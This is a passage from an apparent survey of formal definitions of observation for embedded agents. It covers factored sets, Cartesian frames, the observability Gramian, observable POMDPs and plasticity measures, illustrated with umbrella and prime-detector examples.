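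The second condition also handles the prisoner in the windowless cell, who has no effect on the weather. He does not observe rain as long as something he can do on a sunny day matters to him. If nothing he does matters to him, he observes every event that W settles, much as an agent with only one option observes everything in a Cartesian frame.

The woman at the light switch fails the first condition because her choice affects the lamp. Garrabrant also applies the definition to two puzzles about predictors. The first condition fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the second fails in counterfactual mugging.

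### One part of the agent for each answer

An agent that sees the sky needs to respond to both sun and rain, so its policy as a whole can't safely assume either. Garrabrant therefore gives a second definition, under which A observes a partition X if A is orthogonal to X and is made up of parts, one for each cell of X. Each part must be orthogonal to W given that its cell is false.

In the three-factor umbrella model, let A be the policy and let W record the weather and whether the agent carries its umbrella. All the candidates in the table are orthogonal to the weather, so only the second condition is in doubt:

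| Candidate | Event | Its history if the event is false | History of W if the event is false | Observes the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain choice | Rain | Rain choice | Sun choice | Yes |
| Sun choice | Rain | Sun choice | Sun choice | No |
| Whole policy | Rain | Both choices | Sun choice | No |
| Rain choice | Sun | Rain choice | Rain choice | No |
| Sun choice | Sun | Sun choice | Rain choice | Yes |

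The rain choice observes rain, the sun choice observes sun, and together they make up the policy. The agent therefore observes the weather, although its policy as a whole doesn't observe the event "rain". In a Cartesian frame, an agent that observes rain also observes "not rain", whereas here the rain choice can safely assume that it is raining but can't safely assume the opposite.

A has to be the agent's policy, not its act. If an agent carries its umbrella only in rain, the weather is in the history of that act, so the act isn't orthogonal to the weather. If A were the act, the agent would fail to observe the weather because it responded to it.

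Nothing in the definition requires A to be an agent either. The wet sidewalk has the same three-factor structure as the umbrella world, so its two dispositions, one for each kind of weather, to get wet or stay dry, observe the weather with respect to rain and wetness. Like Wolpert's rock, the sidewalk can pass a formal test for observation but has no use for the result. Garrabrant told Filan that he finds it useful for such definitions to cover partitions nobody would think of as agents, and that he felt more confused about how to define an agent in this theory than he had before it.

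### The same umbrella with two factors

A single factor with four cells, the policy, can replace the rain choice and the sun choice. This changes only the factorization. The model still has the same eight elements, and they still represent the same four worlds.

The policy is still orthogonal to the weather, but for the agent to observe the weather, the policy must also split into a part for rain and a part for sun. Each part is a question about the policy, such as "Does the agent carry its umbrella in rain?" In this model, every question about the policy with more than one answer has the policy factor in its history. On sunny days, W does too, because the policy determines whether the agent carries its umbrella. The part for rain can therefore be orthogonal to W in sun only if it has a single cell. By the same reasoning, the part for sun must also have a single cell. Two single-cell parts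 can't distinguish four policies, so the agent doesn't observe the weather.

| | Three factors | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| History of what the agent would do in rain | Rain choice | Policy |
| History of W on sunny days | Sun choice | Policy |
| Does the agent observe the weather? | Yes | No |
| Is rain observable in the matching Cartesian frame? | Yes | Yes |

The last row is the same for both models because both produce the frame for the agent at the window. More generally, Garrabrant points out that a two-factor model is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't record which factor is the agent and which is the environment.

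The two theories disagree because they treat the agent's parts differently. Under the multiplicative definition for frames, the agent's table only has to be equivalent to the table of a suitable team, whether or not the modeller described the agent as a team. In a factored set, the modeller has to specify how the agent is divided into parts. The three-factor umbrella model, for example, represents one member of the team by a single factor and the whole team by a pair of factors.

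Probability gives one reason why the division matters. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be a person who always carries an umbrella or one who never does. On a sunny day, seeing the umbrella shows what the agent would have done in rain. The two-factor model allows this because it doesn't restrict the probabilities of the four policies. The three-factor model rules it out because it guarantees that the agent's choice in rain is independent of its choice in sun.

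But this is a fact about how the agent chooses, and it seems strange for observation to depend on that. In both models the agent has the same view of the sky and can follow the same four policies. Recording the weather and the umbrella wouldn't distinguish the models either, because each day shows what the agent does in only one kind of weather, and any frequencies of *ur*, *us*, *nr* and *ns* fit both models equally well.

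Garrabrant suggests that orthogonality may be something an agent assumes in order to make a decision, as well as a property of the world. On this more favourable interpretation, the two models could describe two ways for the same agent to decide. It can choose a complete policy, which means considering both rain and sun, or it can decide what to do in rain separately and leave sun for later. Factored sets show when the second way is safe, but they don't show that the agent's decisions actually divide this way.

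### What the agent cares about

An agent's choice nearly always changes something in the worlds where an event is false, even if only the positions of a few air molecules. W prevents these effects from ruling out observation.

Whether the agent observes the weather can depend on what the modeller includes in W, as the example of the neighbour with the ice cream shows. In the three-factor model, he gives the agent ice cream on sunny days exactly when its rain choice is to leave the umbrella. If W records the ice cream, then on sunny days the history of W includes the rain choice. The rain choice can no longer ignore those days, so the agent doesn't observe the weather. If the agent dislikes ice cream and would throw it away, the modeller can leave the ice cream out of W, and the agent observes the weather again, even though its eyes and the neighbour's behaviour haven't changed.

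W can also be too fine. If it distinguishes all eight elements, then even on sunny days it includes what the agent would have done in rain, and the rain choice affects that. So an agent that cared about its unused intentions would observe nothing about the weather.

A modeller using Cartesian frames can get a similar effect by merging worlds that differ only in things the agent doesn't care about. What the agent cares about is then built into the set of possible worlds. With factored sets, it is represented by a separate partition, so the same model of the world can be used for two agents who care about different things.

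### Which came first?

Garrabrant thinks factored sets capture a meaningful notion of time and Cartesian frames mostly fail to. In a factored set, one partition comes before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the two histories differ. In the three-factor umbrella model, the weather and the agent's policy both come strictly before whether the agent carries its umbrella, but neither comes before the other.

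With only two factors, there are four possible histories: neither factor, the agent's factor, the environment's factor, or both. If a morning forecast and an evening storm both belong to the environment, they probably have the same history. With more factors, more events can be put in order. Garrabrant told Filan that he had wanted Cartesian frames to derive time from something simpler. He was dissatisfied because the frames relied on the assumption that someone could vary the agent and the environment independently, and trying to explain that independence led him to orthogonality.

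Statistics can sometimes reveal the order. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the agent's umbrella matches the weather on 90% of rainy days and 90% of sunny ones:

| World | Share of days |
|---|---|
| *ur* | 27% |
| *nr* | 3% |
| *us* | 7% |
| *ns* | 63% |

The weather is independent of whether there is a match. The umbrella isn't, because there is a match on 79% of days with it and 95% of days without it. Garrabrant's argument, which he gives for a pair of bits, then shows that the weather comes first:

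- The umbrella and the match together determine the weather, so every factor in the weather's history is in the history of the umbrella or of the match.
- If the weather and the match are orthogonal, their histories have nothing in common. The weather's whole history must therefore lie within the umbrella's.
- By the same reasoning, so does the history of the match. This history isn't empty, because the umbrella sometimes matches and sometimes doesn't, so the umbrella's history is larger than the weather's.

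The argument assumes that the independence in the data reflects the factors and isn't a coincidence. Rohin Shah notes that fair coins are an exception to this assumption. If it rained on exactly half of all days, the umbrella would also be independent of the match, and by the same reasoning the umbrella would come before the weather.

This account of time may also help with loops, a particular problem for embedded agents. Filan gives the example of a Go player who makes a move because of what they expect it to lead to. If the prediction is a function of the outcome, the outcome seems to cause the prediction, which causes the move, which causes the outcome. Garrabrant answers that the prediction is a coarser version of the outcome. The history of a coarser partition is contained in the history of a finer one, so the prediction can come before the move, and the move before the full outcome.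 This works only for predictions that are always right because, as Garrabrant acknowledges, a noisy prediction isn't just a coarser version of what happens.

### Later work

The theory began with finite sets, but Garrabrant conjectured that his theorem connecting orthogonality with independence would also hold for infinite sets with finitely many factors. Mayer (2023), in *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces*, proves it for all measurable spaces (spaces on which probabilities can be defined) with finitely many factors.

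In December 2024, researchers introduced factored space models as an alternative to causal graphs for situations in which some variables are exact functions of others. For example, a thermometer might display the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a café's sales might depend on the temperature. Anyone who knows one reading learns nothing more about sales from the other. A graph that represented every such independence would have no arrow between sales and either reading, and would wrongly imply that sales are independent of the temperature. In a factored space, the two readings are the same partition with the same history, so this problem doesn't arise. The researchers also proved that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that fits the factors. This generalises the standard theorem about which independences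 a causal graph implies.

A related theory from the same month allows a variable's history to change with circumstances. For example, on rainy days, the history of whether the agent carries its umbrella is the rain choice, and on sunny days it is the sun choice. The definition of observing a partition relies on the same contrast between cases.

Research on finite factored sets has mostly developed the mathematics of independence. LessWrong's index of posts on the topic includes worked examples, infinite versions and translations into Bayesian networks, but none of the titles mentions observation. The definitions of observation come from a closing section of *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that Garrabrant calls "much more speculative than the rest of the paper". He warns that some of the ideas will very likely be dead ends and some of the claims may not survive further study.

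## Does the answer depend on how the world is described and where the agent ends?

With finite factored sets, a modeller can change whether an agent observes the weather by changing which features of the world to include in W, the partition for what the agent cares about. Cartesian frames have no such separate partition, but the amount of detail in each possible world has a similar effect.

### The prime detector

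In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, Garrabrant describes an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. The AI can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then give either that answer or the opposite one. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without working out the answer and stay cool. Or it can waste energy, which makes it just as hot as working out the answer would, and then say "prime" or "not prime" regardless of the number.

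| Option | The number is prime | The number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Think, answer correctly | Right, hot | Right, hot |
| Think, answer incorrectly | Wrong, hot | Wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" | Right, cool | Wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" | Wrong, cool | Right, cool |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | Right, hot | Wrong, hot |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | Wrong, hot | Right, hot |

Each world records whether the number is prime, whether the answer is right and whether the AI is hot, so there are eight worlds. To observe whether the number is prime, the AI must be able to follow any one of its options when the number is prime and any other when it isn't. If the AI could follow "say 'prime'" for primes and "say 'not prime'" for other numbers, it would always be right and never get hot. No row has this result, so the AI can't observe whether the number is prime.

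If we drop the temperature from the description, the last two rows duplicate the two above them, and the remaining four rows cover every combination of right and wrong answers. The table now has the same structure as the one for the agent at the window, so the AI observes whether the number is prime, even though neither the AI nor its arithmetic has changed.

The difference arises because a conditional policy must be indistinguishable from one option when the event holds and from another when it doesn't. An AI that thinks before saying "prime" gives the same answer as one that says it without thinking, but it is hotter. The two are therefore distinguishable if the description includes temperature, but may not be if it leaves temperature out. Garrabrant concludes that what an agent observes depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the event.

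When the description includes temperature, the AI in the original example fails to observe whether the number is prime only because it could have stayed cool. If its processor always ran hot, the two cool options would disappear. The four hot rows contain every combination of right and wrong answers, so the AI would then observe whether the number is prime, even with temperature in the description.

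### More detail, less observation

Garrabrant proves that an observable event stays observable under a coarser description, as long as that description can still express the event. If an option matches a₀ when the event holds and a₁ when it doesn't, it still matches them after details are dropped. The converse is false, because the event in the prime detector example is observable under the coarser description but not under the finer one.

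Control doesn't depend on the description level in this way. If both descriptions can express an event, the agent can ensure that event under one description exactly when it can under the other, because adding details to the worlds in a row doesn't move any of them into or out of the event.

An agent can observe almost nothing if worlds are described in very fine detail. Suppose each world records which option the agent took, and let a₀ and a₁ be two different options. An option that matches a₀ in rain must then be a₀ itself, and an option that matches a₁ in sun must be a₁. No option can be both, so an agent with two or more options can't observe the weather, or any other event that might or might not happen. Real agents are close to this case, since different decisions usually leave different traces in their memories.

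Very coarse descriptions have the opposite problem. If we drop the umbrella from the description of the agent without a window, only two worlds remain, rain and sun. The rows for carrying the umbrella and leaving it are then identical, so the agent in effect has a single option. It therefore observes the weather by Garrabrant's definition, although it still can't see the sky.

A modeller therefore needs a reason to choose one level over another. One sensible rule is to keep the details that matter to the agent. If the AI has to pay for its electricity, the finer description correctly shows that it can't get the right answer every time for free. This difficulty is a case of what decision theorists call the problem of small worlds, in which the best choice in a simplified model may not be the best in a fuller one.

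Partition knowledge responds to detail in the opposite way. Coarsening the description can take away an agent's knowledge of an event but can't give it knowledge it didn't already have, because two worlds that give the agent the same local state still do so after the modeller drops some details. Suppose the AI can only think and answer correctly, or say "prime" without thinking, and its local state consists of its answer and its temperature. If it has just said "prime" and is hot, the number must be prime, so the AI knows that it is. Without the temperature, its local state is only the answer "prime", which it could also have given for a number that isn't prime, so it no longer knows whether the number is prime.

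### Moving a fact out of the agent

The modeller also decides where the agent ends. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant criticises traditional models for treating the agent and the environment as basic, with a simple and stable relation between them. In his theory, a modeller can move the boundary between them by externalizing a fact, which transfers the agent's control over that fact to the environment.

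Suppose the woman at the light switch also decides whether to read or sleep. Her four options are to read or sleep with the lamp on, and to read or sleep with it off. Her table has one column, which contains worlds with the lamp on and worlds with it off, so she can't observe whether it is on. Externalizing the lamp gives the environment two options, "on" and "off". The woman now chooses what to do in each case, so she can always read, always sleep, read only if the lamp is on, or read only if it is off. In this new table, she can observe whether the lamp is on.

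Garrabrant suggests a weaker notion of observation, under which an agent observes an event if the event is observable after the modeller externalizes it. He thinks this might agree better with intuition. It differs from the original notion only for events the agent can influence, because externalizing any other event does not change the table. The agent without a window therefore still does not observe the weather.

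The weaker notion better handles the agent that can seed clouds on one rare kind of day. Under the original definition, this slight influence prevents the agent from observing rain. Under the weaker one, the agent observes rain as long as it can see the sky before deciding about its umbrella. The woman's case is less clear. She can use the fact that the lamp is on when she decides whether to read, but most people would say she turned it on, not that she observed it. The weaker notion fits the idea of conditioning but gives up non-influence.

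Externalizing and coarsening can both make an unobservable event observable, and Garrabrant thought the two might be unified. Ramana Kumar used the prime detector to give an argument against this. Instead of deleting the temperature, Kumar replaced every cool world with the corresponding hot one. This changes the table's structure in the same way, but the result is still a table over the original worlds, which makes it easier to compare with the others.

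Kumar's table contains only the four hot worlds. Externalizing a fact changes who chooses among the worlds in a table, but not which worlds appear there. The prime detector's table therefore keeps all eight worlds, whichever fact the modeller externalizes. Equivalent tables contain the same worlds, so externalizing can't produce a table equivalent to Kumar's.

Externalizing the temperature, for example, means the environment determines whether the AI is hot or cool. When the AI is cool, it can still give only a fixed answer, so it can't observe whether the number is prime. Kumar called the result "suggestive". It shows that the two operations do different things, but it doesn't rule out a broader theory that covers both.

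### Perception when nobody has drawn the edge

Externalizing moves a boundary between agent and environment that someone has already drawn. Rohin Shah warns against expecting Cartesian frames to show how to find agents in a neural network. Other researchers have tried to define perception for systems whose laws are stated without reference to agents.

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, study Markov chains with many parts, such as a grid of cells that all update by the same rule. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid, although the rule refers only to single cells and their neighbours.

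They begin with the ordinary case, in which the agent's memory and its environment are already separate. Two states of the environment count as the same perception if they give the same probabilities for the memory's next state, whatever its current state. If rain and a lawn sprinkler are equally likely to wet a sleeve, they are the same perception for the sleeve. If rain wets it 90% of the time and a sprinkler 50% of the time, they are different perceptions, even though one wet sleeve doesn't show which of them occurred. A perception in this sense is a class of environment states that affect the memory in the same way, and an agent may be unable to tell which of its perceptions it is having.

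A glider has no fixed memory cells because it moves, and a complete record of its path includes everything the environment did to it. Biehl and Polani therefore compare it with other patterns that have the same past up to a given moment but may continue differently. They group together the possible surroundings at that moment that give the same probabilities for the pattern's next step, and each group is a perception. When the pattern is an ordinary memory, this gives the same perceptions as before. The perceptions are unique only if two patterns that share a past but later differ never both occur in one history.

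The definition requires a list of the patterns that count as entities, and Biehl and Polani describe the choice of list as largely independent. The list can change what a glider perceives. If it includes only patterns that remain gliders, then surroundings that would destroy the glider don't count as a perception, because no pattern on the list continues in them. If it also includes patterns that begin as gliders and end as debris, the same surroundings do count. So the dynamics determine what an entity perceives only once the modeller has chosen the entities. The modeller may choose them using a criterion that depends on the dynamics, such as how closely a pattern's parts are integrated, but still has to choose the criterion.

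### The world an agent can sense and affect

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that each animal has its own world, or Umwelt, made up of the things that affect it and that it can affect. Ay and Löhr (2015) formalize this idea in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*. Their model has a world, sensors, an internal state and actuators, all of which the modeller specifies in advance.

The construction starts with the differences between world states that affect the sensors immediately, then adds differences that show up only through action. Two states count as different if some action leads from them, with different probabilities, to states that already count as different. For example, two sealed boxes may look alike although only one contains a marble. An agent with arms can tell them apart by shaking them, because only one rattles. Repeating this step gives all the distinctions that matter to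 the interaction between agent and world, as an outside observer would list them. The agent's Umwelt is a smaller set, containing only those distinctions available from the agent's own perspective.

When an agent has finitely many internal states, its distinctions form a partition, as in epistemic logic, so they include every combination of simpler distinctions. Ay and Löhr point out that the agent may have no part that registers a given combination. A robot might have one sensor for smoke and another for heat, but nothing that responds only when both are present.

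Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An Enactivist-Inspired Mathematical Model of Cognition*, treat brain, body and environment as inseparable parts of one system. They first classify the system's states, for example by sensor reading. They then split the classes only as far as needed for the current class and the next action to determine the next class. They prove that exactly one way of doing this makes the fewest distinctions.

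Suppose a robot moves clockwise around a ring of four rooms, numbered 1 to 4, and can sense only whether a room is lit. Only room 1 is lit:

| How the robot moves | Classes of rooms |
|---|---|
| One room at a time | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| Two rooms at a time | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |

A robot that moves one room at a time reaches the light after a different number of moves from each dark room, so all four rooms are in separate classes. In the same building and with the same sensor, a robot that moves two rooms at a time alternates between rooms 1 and 3, or between rooms 2 and 4. It never sees the light if it starts in room 2 or 4, so those rooms form a single class. Weinstein and colleagues describe such classes as emerging from how the agent and environment are coupled. The dynamics determine the final classes, but the modeller has already chosen the sensor readings and the actions.

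*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues, 2025) defines a minimal observer as having a boundary between inside and outside, along with internal states, inputs, outputs, and rules for updating and acting. The observer's actions change its environment and therefore its later inputs. A thermostat qualifies, but an electron doesn't, partly because it has no definable boundary of this kind.

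They also argue that inside and outside can't be clearly distinguished without an observer. This makes the definition circular if it is supposed to find observers in a physical system, because identifying an observer requires a boundary, which in turn requires an observer. The definition works better as a checklist for a system whose boundary someone has already drawn.

### Which physical event is "my" observation?

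Suppose a robot has a perfect physical model of the room it is in, including the particles in its own body. The model predicts every event in the room but doesn't specify which events are the robot's observations. To connect the model with what it sees, the robot needs a bridge hypothesis, such as "I see red when this wire carries a high voltage."

AIXI doesn't face this problem, because its model already includes a channel between the agent and the environment. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. In a POMDP, the observation function serves as the channel from environment to agent, and the modeller has to supply it, as in the example of the sensor that might be broken.

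Experience can settle some questions about the bridge. The room could contain two identical robots, one facing a red door and the other a blue one. A robot that knows this, but not which of the two it is, can't predict what colour it will see when it switches on its camera. If it sees red, it learns that its camera is the one facing the red door.

Other bridge hypotheses are harder to test. The robot's observation might be the signal that leaves its camera, or it might be the value that arrives in its memory. The two hypotheses make the same predictions while the cable between camera and memory works, but different predictions if someone cuts it. A robot that identifies its observation with the camera's signal expects to go on seeing after the cut, so it has no reason to protect the cable for the sake of its sight.

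Elshatlawy and colleagues describe an approach from physics that locates observation in the observer's memory. Hugh Everett treated observers as automatic machines that store measurement results, and James Hartle later described them as systems that gather and use information. On this view, an observation is a change in the observer's record. That would settle the case of the cable, but someone must still specify which part of the physical world is the record.

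*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) models each sensor, tool or actuator connecting the agent to the world as a "bridge" with two sides. The agent controls the settings on its own side, such as a search query or the mode of a gripper. The environment determines the conditions on the other side, such as whether something blocks the camera's view or whether the agent has permission to use a database. A standard POMDP combines both sides in one function, which makes it harder to see why an agent has failed to learn something.

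Csaky uses this model to distinguish identifying a hidden state from overwriting it. Suppose a latch is equally likely to be open or closed. An agent can look at the latch, or force it shut without looking. Either way, it can then predict the latch's position perfectly, but if it forces the latch shut, it learns nothing about whether the latch was originally open. Csaky proves that an agent can predict an outcome perfectly with no information about the original hidden state, and that it can have any amount of control while learning nothing. Csaky's distinction separates the visitor who looks at the lamp from the woman who switches it on, while Wolpert's definition of inference treats them alike.

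Csaky also calculates how much information a bridge must carry. If a safe has eight equally likely combinations, an agent needs at least three more bits of data to identify the right one. Influence and evidence can draw on the same limited capacity. Suppose everything that links an agent's actions and readings passes through one interface that carries at most ten bits. If the agent's actions account for seven bits of what it later reads, its readings can account for at most three bits of what it later does.

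In Csaky's model, the modeller decides which side of each bridge belongs to the agent and which variable is its observation. The model can then help explain why an agent failed to learn something, but it can't determine which physical event is the observation. With the cut cable, the modeller would first have to decide whether the cable belonged to the robot or to its environment.

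## Can an agent partly observe something?

Under the exact definitions, a tiny effect can mean that an agent does not observe something at all, even when the modeller has settled where the agent ends and what counts as its observation. Suppose an agent decides at eight whether to seed the clouds, sees the sky at nine and then decides whether to take its umbrella. Seeding turns sun into rain on one day in a million and otherwise does nothing. The possible worlds record only the weather and the umbrella.

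As in the earlier cloud-seeding example, the agent doesn't observe rain in the Cartesian frame. In the factored set, the seeding decision is part of both the agent's policy and the weather's history. The policy therefore isn't orthogonal to the weather, so the agent doesn't observe the weather here either. Neither definition uses the one-in-a-million figure, so the result would be the same if seeding worked every other day.

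Both definitions are just as strict about sensors. If the agent relies on a sensor that is wrong once in a million readings, no policy lets it carry the umbrella on every rainy day and leave it at home on every sunny one, so it observes the reading but not the rain.

Small leaks like these are normal for an embedded agent. Someone who leans over a thermometer to read it also warms it slightly.

But the leaks may hardly matter. Suppose, as before, that carrying an umbrella gains 10 points in rain and loses 5 in sun. An agent that ignores its power over the clouds can lose at most 15 points on the rare day, or 0.000015 points a day on average.

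### How far apart the readings are

Control theory has a graded version of its rank test, based on a matrix called the observability Gramian:

W = CᵀC + AᵀCᵀCA + … + (Aᵀ)ᴷCᵀCAᴷ

The ᵀ means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped, and K is the last step at which the instruments take a reading. If two initial states differ by d, their readings at step k differ by CAᵏd, and dᵀWd is the sum of the squares of these differences. *Sensor Importance towards Observability Degree via Shapley Values* (Ravindra, 2025) derives the formula in this way from the total "energy" of the readings. The system is observable exactly when dᵀWd is positive for every nonzero d.

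The smallest eigenvalue of W is the smallest value dᵀWd can take when d has length 1, so it measures how strongly the readings respond to the difference that is hardest to see. The trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, measures how strongly the readings respond overall.

Take the drone with a sensor for its height but none for its vertical speed. Its speed is constant, and it takes two height readings τ seconds apart. The observability matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, τ), so W has rows (2, τ) and (τ, τ²):

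| Time between readings | Trace | Smallest eigenvalue | Smallest divided by largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 seconds | 2.01 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 1 second | 3 | 0.382 | 0.146 |

The drone passes the rank test in the second and third rows, but a one-centimetre error in the difference between the two readings makes the calculated speed wrong by 10 centimetres a second in the second row and by only 1 in the third. The trace barely reflects this sensitivity to error, and is 2 even when both readings are taken at the same moment and the speed cannot be calculated from them. Ravindra therefore recommends the smallest eigenvalue for most applications.

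The last column gives a coefficient that Bernard Friedland proposed in 1975. Aguirre and colleagues report that for the Rössler system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, it averages 0.133 when the instrument measures y, 0.022 when it measures x and 0.006 when it measures z. They warn that the coefficient, unlike the rank, depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, measuring the drone's speed in tens of metres per second instead of metres per second changes the second row of the table into the third, although the drone and its sensor are the same.

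Engineers use several such measures. Kazma and Taha (2026), in *Connections Between Determinantal Point Processes and Gramians in Control*, list the rank, the smallest eigenvalue, the trace and the logarithm of the determinant, which is related to the volume of the region of likely estimation errors. *Sensor Placement on a Cantilever Beam Using Observability Gramians* (2025) combines two measures, with a weight of 5 chosen empirically. For nonlinear systems, *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) builds a similar matrix by slightly raising and lowering each number in the initial state and comparing the outputs. *The Observability in Unobservable Systems* (2022) grades variables individually. An observer may be able to estimate some of them well even if the system as a whole is unobservable.

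Like the rank test, the Gramian leaves out the matrix B, which describes the effect of inputs. An agent's influence on the state therefore doesn't reduce how observable the state is by this measure, however often the agent acts.

### Telling beliefs apart

The corresponding condition for POMDPs compares beliefs instead of states. Write Ob for the probabilities that a belief b gives to the possible readings. The sensor is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

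‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖,

where ‖ ‖ means adding up the absolute differences between the probabilities. For the rain sensor that is right 80% of the time, a belief p in rain gives the reading "rain" a probability of 0.2 + 0.6p. Differences between beliefs therefore shrink to 0.6 of their size, and γ is 0.6. A perfect sensor has a γ of 1, and one that reads at random has a γ of 0.

γ can be 0 even if every state gives different probabilities of readings. Suppose a sensor always reads "dry" in sun, always reads "wet" in a downpour, and reads either with equal probability in drizzle. An agent that is certain of drizzle expects the same readings as one that thinks sun and a downpour are equally likely, so γ is 0. γ can be positive only if there are at least as many possible readings as states.

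Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, show how this condition helps with planning. In general, the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen and done, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. But if γ is positive, old information soon stops mattering. Suppose one agent starts with the correct belief and another treats all S states as equally likely. After both update on the same t readings, the average difference between their beliefs is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗS. For the rain sensor, this is below 0.002 after 50 readings, no matter how the weather changes.

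A planner can therefore consider only recent history. Golowich and colleagues give a method that comes within ε of the best possible score in a time of

H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where H is the number of steps, O and A are the numbers of readings and actions, and C is a constant. Because the exponent grows only with a logarithm, this is far faster than exponential time, though slower than polynomial time.

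The condition restricts the sensor but not how the state changes, so it suits an embedded agent, whose actions may affect the weather to any degree. Informative readings also help an agent that doesn't know the model in advance. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) shows that under a similar condition, the amount of experience such an agent needs grows only polynomially. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) extends the condition to several readings in a row. That would help with the drizzle sensor if the weather stays the same, because two different readings can then occur only in drizzle.

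*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gets a similar planning result from a weaker condition. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from one reading is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. The drizzle sensor has a ρ of 0.5. The rule guesses sun or drizzle when the sensor reads "dry", and a downpour or drizzle when it reads "wet", either way with equal probability. Over enough recent readings, at least one guess is almost certainly right. The planner doesn't know which, so it tracks the probability that each was the last correct one. The paper also shows that ρ is easy to compute, while finding the best γ is NP-hard.

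But ρ is a poor measure of observation. With only two kinds of weather, an agent without a window can toss a coin and be right half the time, so it also has a ρ of 0.5. Decodability makes planning easier, but that doesn't mean the readings are informative.

### How much the readings change what the agent does

The measures so far ignore whether the agent uses its readings. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure exactly that. They define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions:

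I(O₁…Oₙ → A₁…Aₙ) = Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each term measures how much the observations so far reveal about the agent's next action, beyond what its earlier actions reveal. If the modeller allows several environments, plasticity is the highest value among them.

Suppose rain and sun are equally likely each day, whatever happened before. An agent that sees the sky and carries its umbrella only in rain has a plasticity of one bit a day. An agent that always carries its umbrella, or tosses a coin to decide, has zero plasticity. Under the Cartesian frames definition, by contrast, an agent whose only option is to always carry its umbrella observes everything.

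Plasticity is also zero in any deterministic environment. If rain and sun strictly alternate, an agent that looks at the sky and acts accordingly still has zero plasticity, because the weather couldn't have been otherwise. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could instead measure how observations affect the agent's memory. An agent that remembers only a few observations may be uncertain even about a deterministic environment.

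Information in the other direction, from actions to observations, is called empowerment. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity and empowerment, measured over the same period, can't together exceed a limit set by the period's length and the numbers of possible actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, a coin toss controls the light and the lever does nothing. The lever's control increases gradually from room to room until it is complete in the last. The mouse can learn most from the light in the first room and has most control over it in the last.

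This is a graded counterpart to the theorem that an agent can't both control and observe the same event. An agent whose cloud seeding works on one day in a million has at most a millionth of a bit of influence over each day's weather, so its plasticity can reach almost the full limit.

Plasticity doesn't measure how much the agent learns about the world. If the agent carries its umbrella exactly when the 80% sensor reads "rain", its plasticity is one bit a day, but each reading carries only 0.28 bits of information about the weather. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, trained an agent to maximise a version of plasticity in a small world with two rooms. Its moves worked as intended in one room but took it to a random place in the other. The agent headed for the random room, where it always had something new to react to but could learn nothing useful.

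### Two devices that are usually right

Wolpert grades inference by accuracy. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. For each question, the device uses the setup with the best average score, and its accuracy is the mean of these averages over all the questions. For yes-or-no facts, perfect answers give an accuracy of 1, and answers chosen by coin toss give 0.

Suppose Alice and Bob try to infer each other's answers. Each has two setups, one for "Is the other's answer 'yes'?" and one for "Is the other's answer 'no'?", and all four combinations are equally likely. Wolpert proves that their accuracies multiply to at most 1/4. In this case there is a short proof:

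- If both get the same question, both can be right, so their scores add up to at most 2.
- If they get different questions, one is right only if their answers match and the other only if they differ. Exactly one is right, so their scores add up to 0.

The average total is therefore at most 1, and two accuracies that add up to at most 1 can't have a product above 1/4. If Alice is perfect, Bob can do no better than chance. They can also each have an accuracy of 1/2, for example by answering one question perfectly and guessing on the other.

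The limit depends on how often each combination occurs. Wolpert's second demon theorem, which says that Alice and Bob can't both be certain of success, requires only that every combination be possible. If different questions are possible but extremely rare, both accuracies can be arbitrarily close to 1. Wolpert says the theorem then becomes "barely true". Exact impossibility results can therefore be as brittle as exact definitions, since they may rule out perfect observation but still allow almost perfect observation.

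### Almost observing in a Cartesian frame

Garrabrant preferred the multiplicative definition of observation to the additive one because it can allow a member of the team a small effect outside its own cell. In the cloud seeder example, under the additive definition, assuming rain and assuming sun both delete the rare day from the table, so neither the rain agent nor the sun agent takes it into account. If the multiplicative definition allows small effects, the rare day can stay in the table, and the members of the team can take it into account when making their choices.

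Garrabrant makes this argument informally, and nobody seems to have turned it into a definition of approximate observation. Such a definition would need a criterion for what counts as a small effect, but a Cartesian frame contains neither probabilities nor values.

A simple bound suggests how partial observation might be defined. Suppose the agent can't affect the weather, but what it would do in rain can change its average score on sunny days by up to δ points. If it chooses the best act for rain and ignores the effect on sunny days, it loses at most δ times the probability of sun. If the neighbour gives out ice cream worth 20 points on one sunny day in a thousand, δ is 0.02. With sun on 70% of days, the agent loses at most 0.014 points a day on average. But if he gives out a prize worth a million points instead, δ is 1,000. A rare effect can therefore be large, so a useful definition would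 have to include how many points are at stake.

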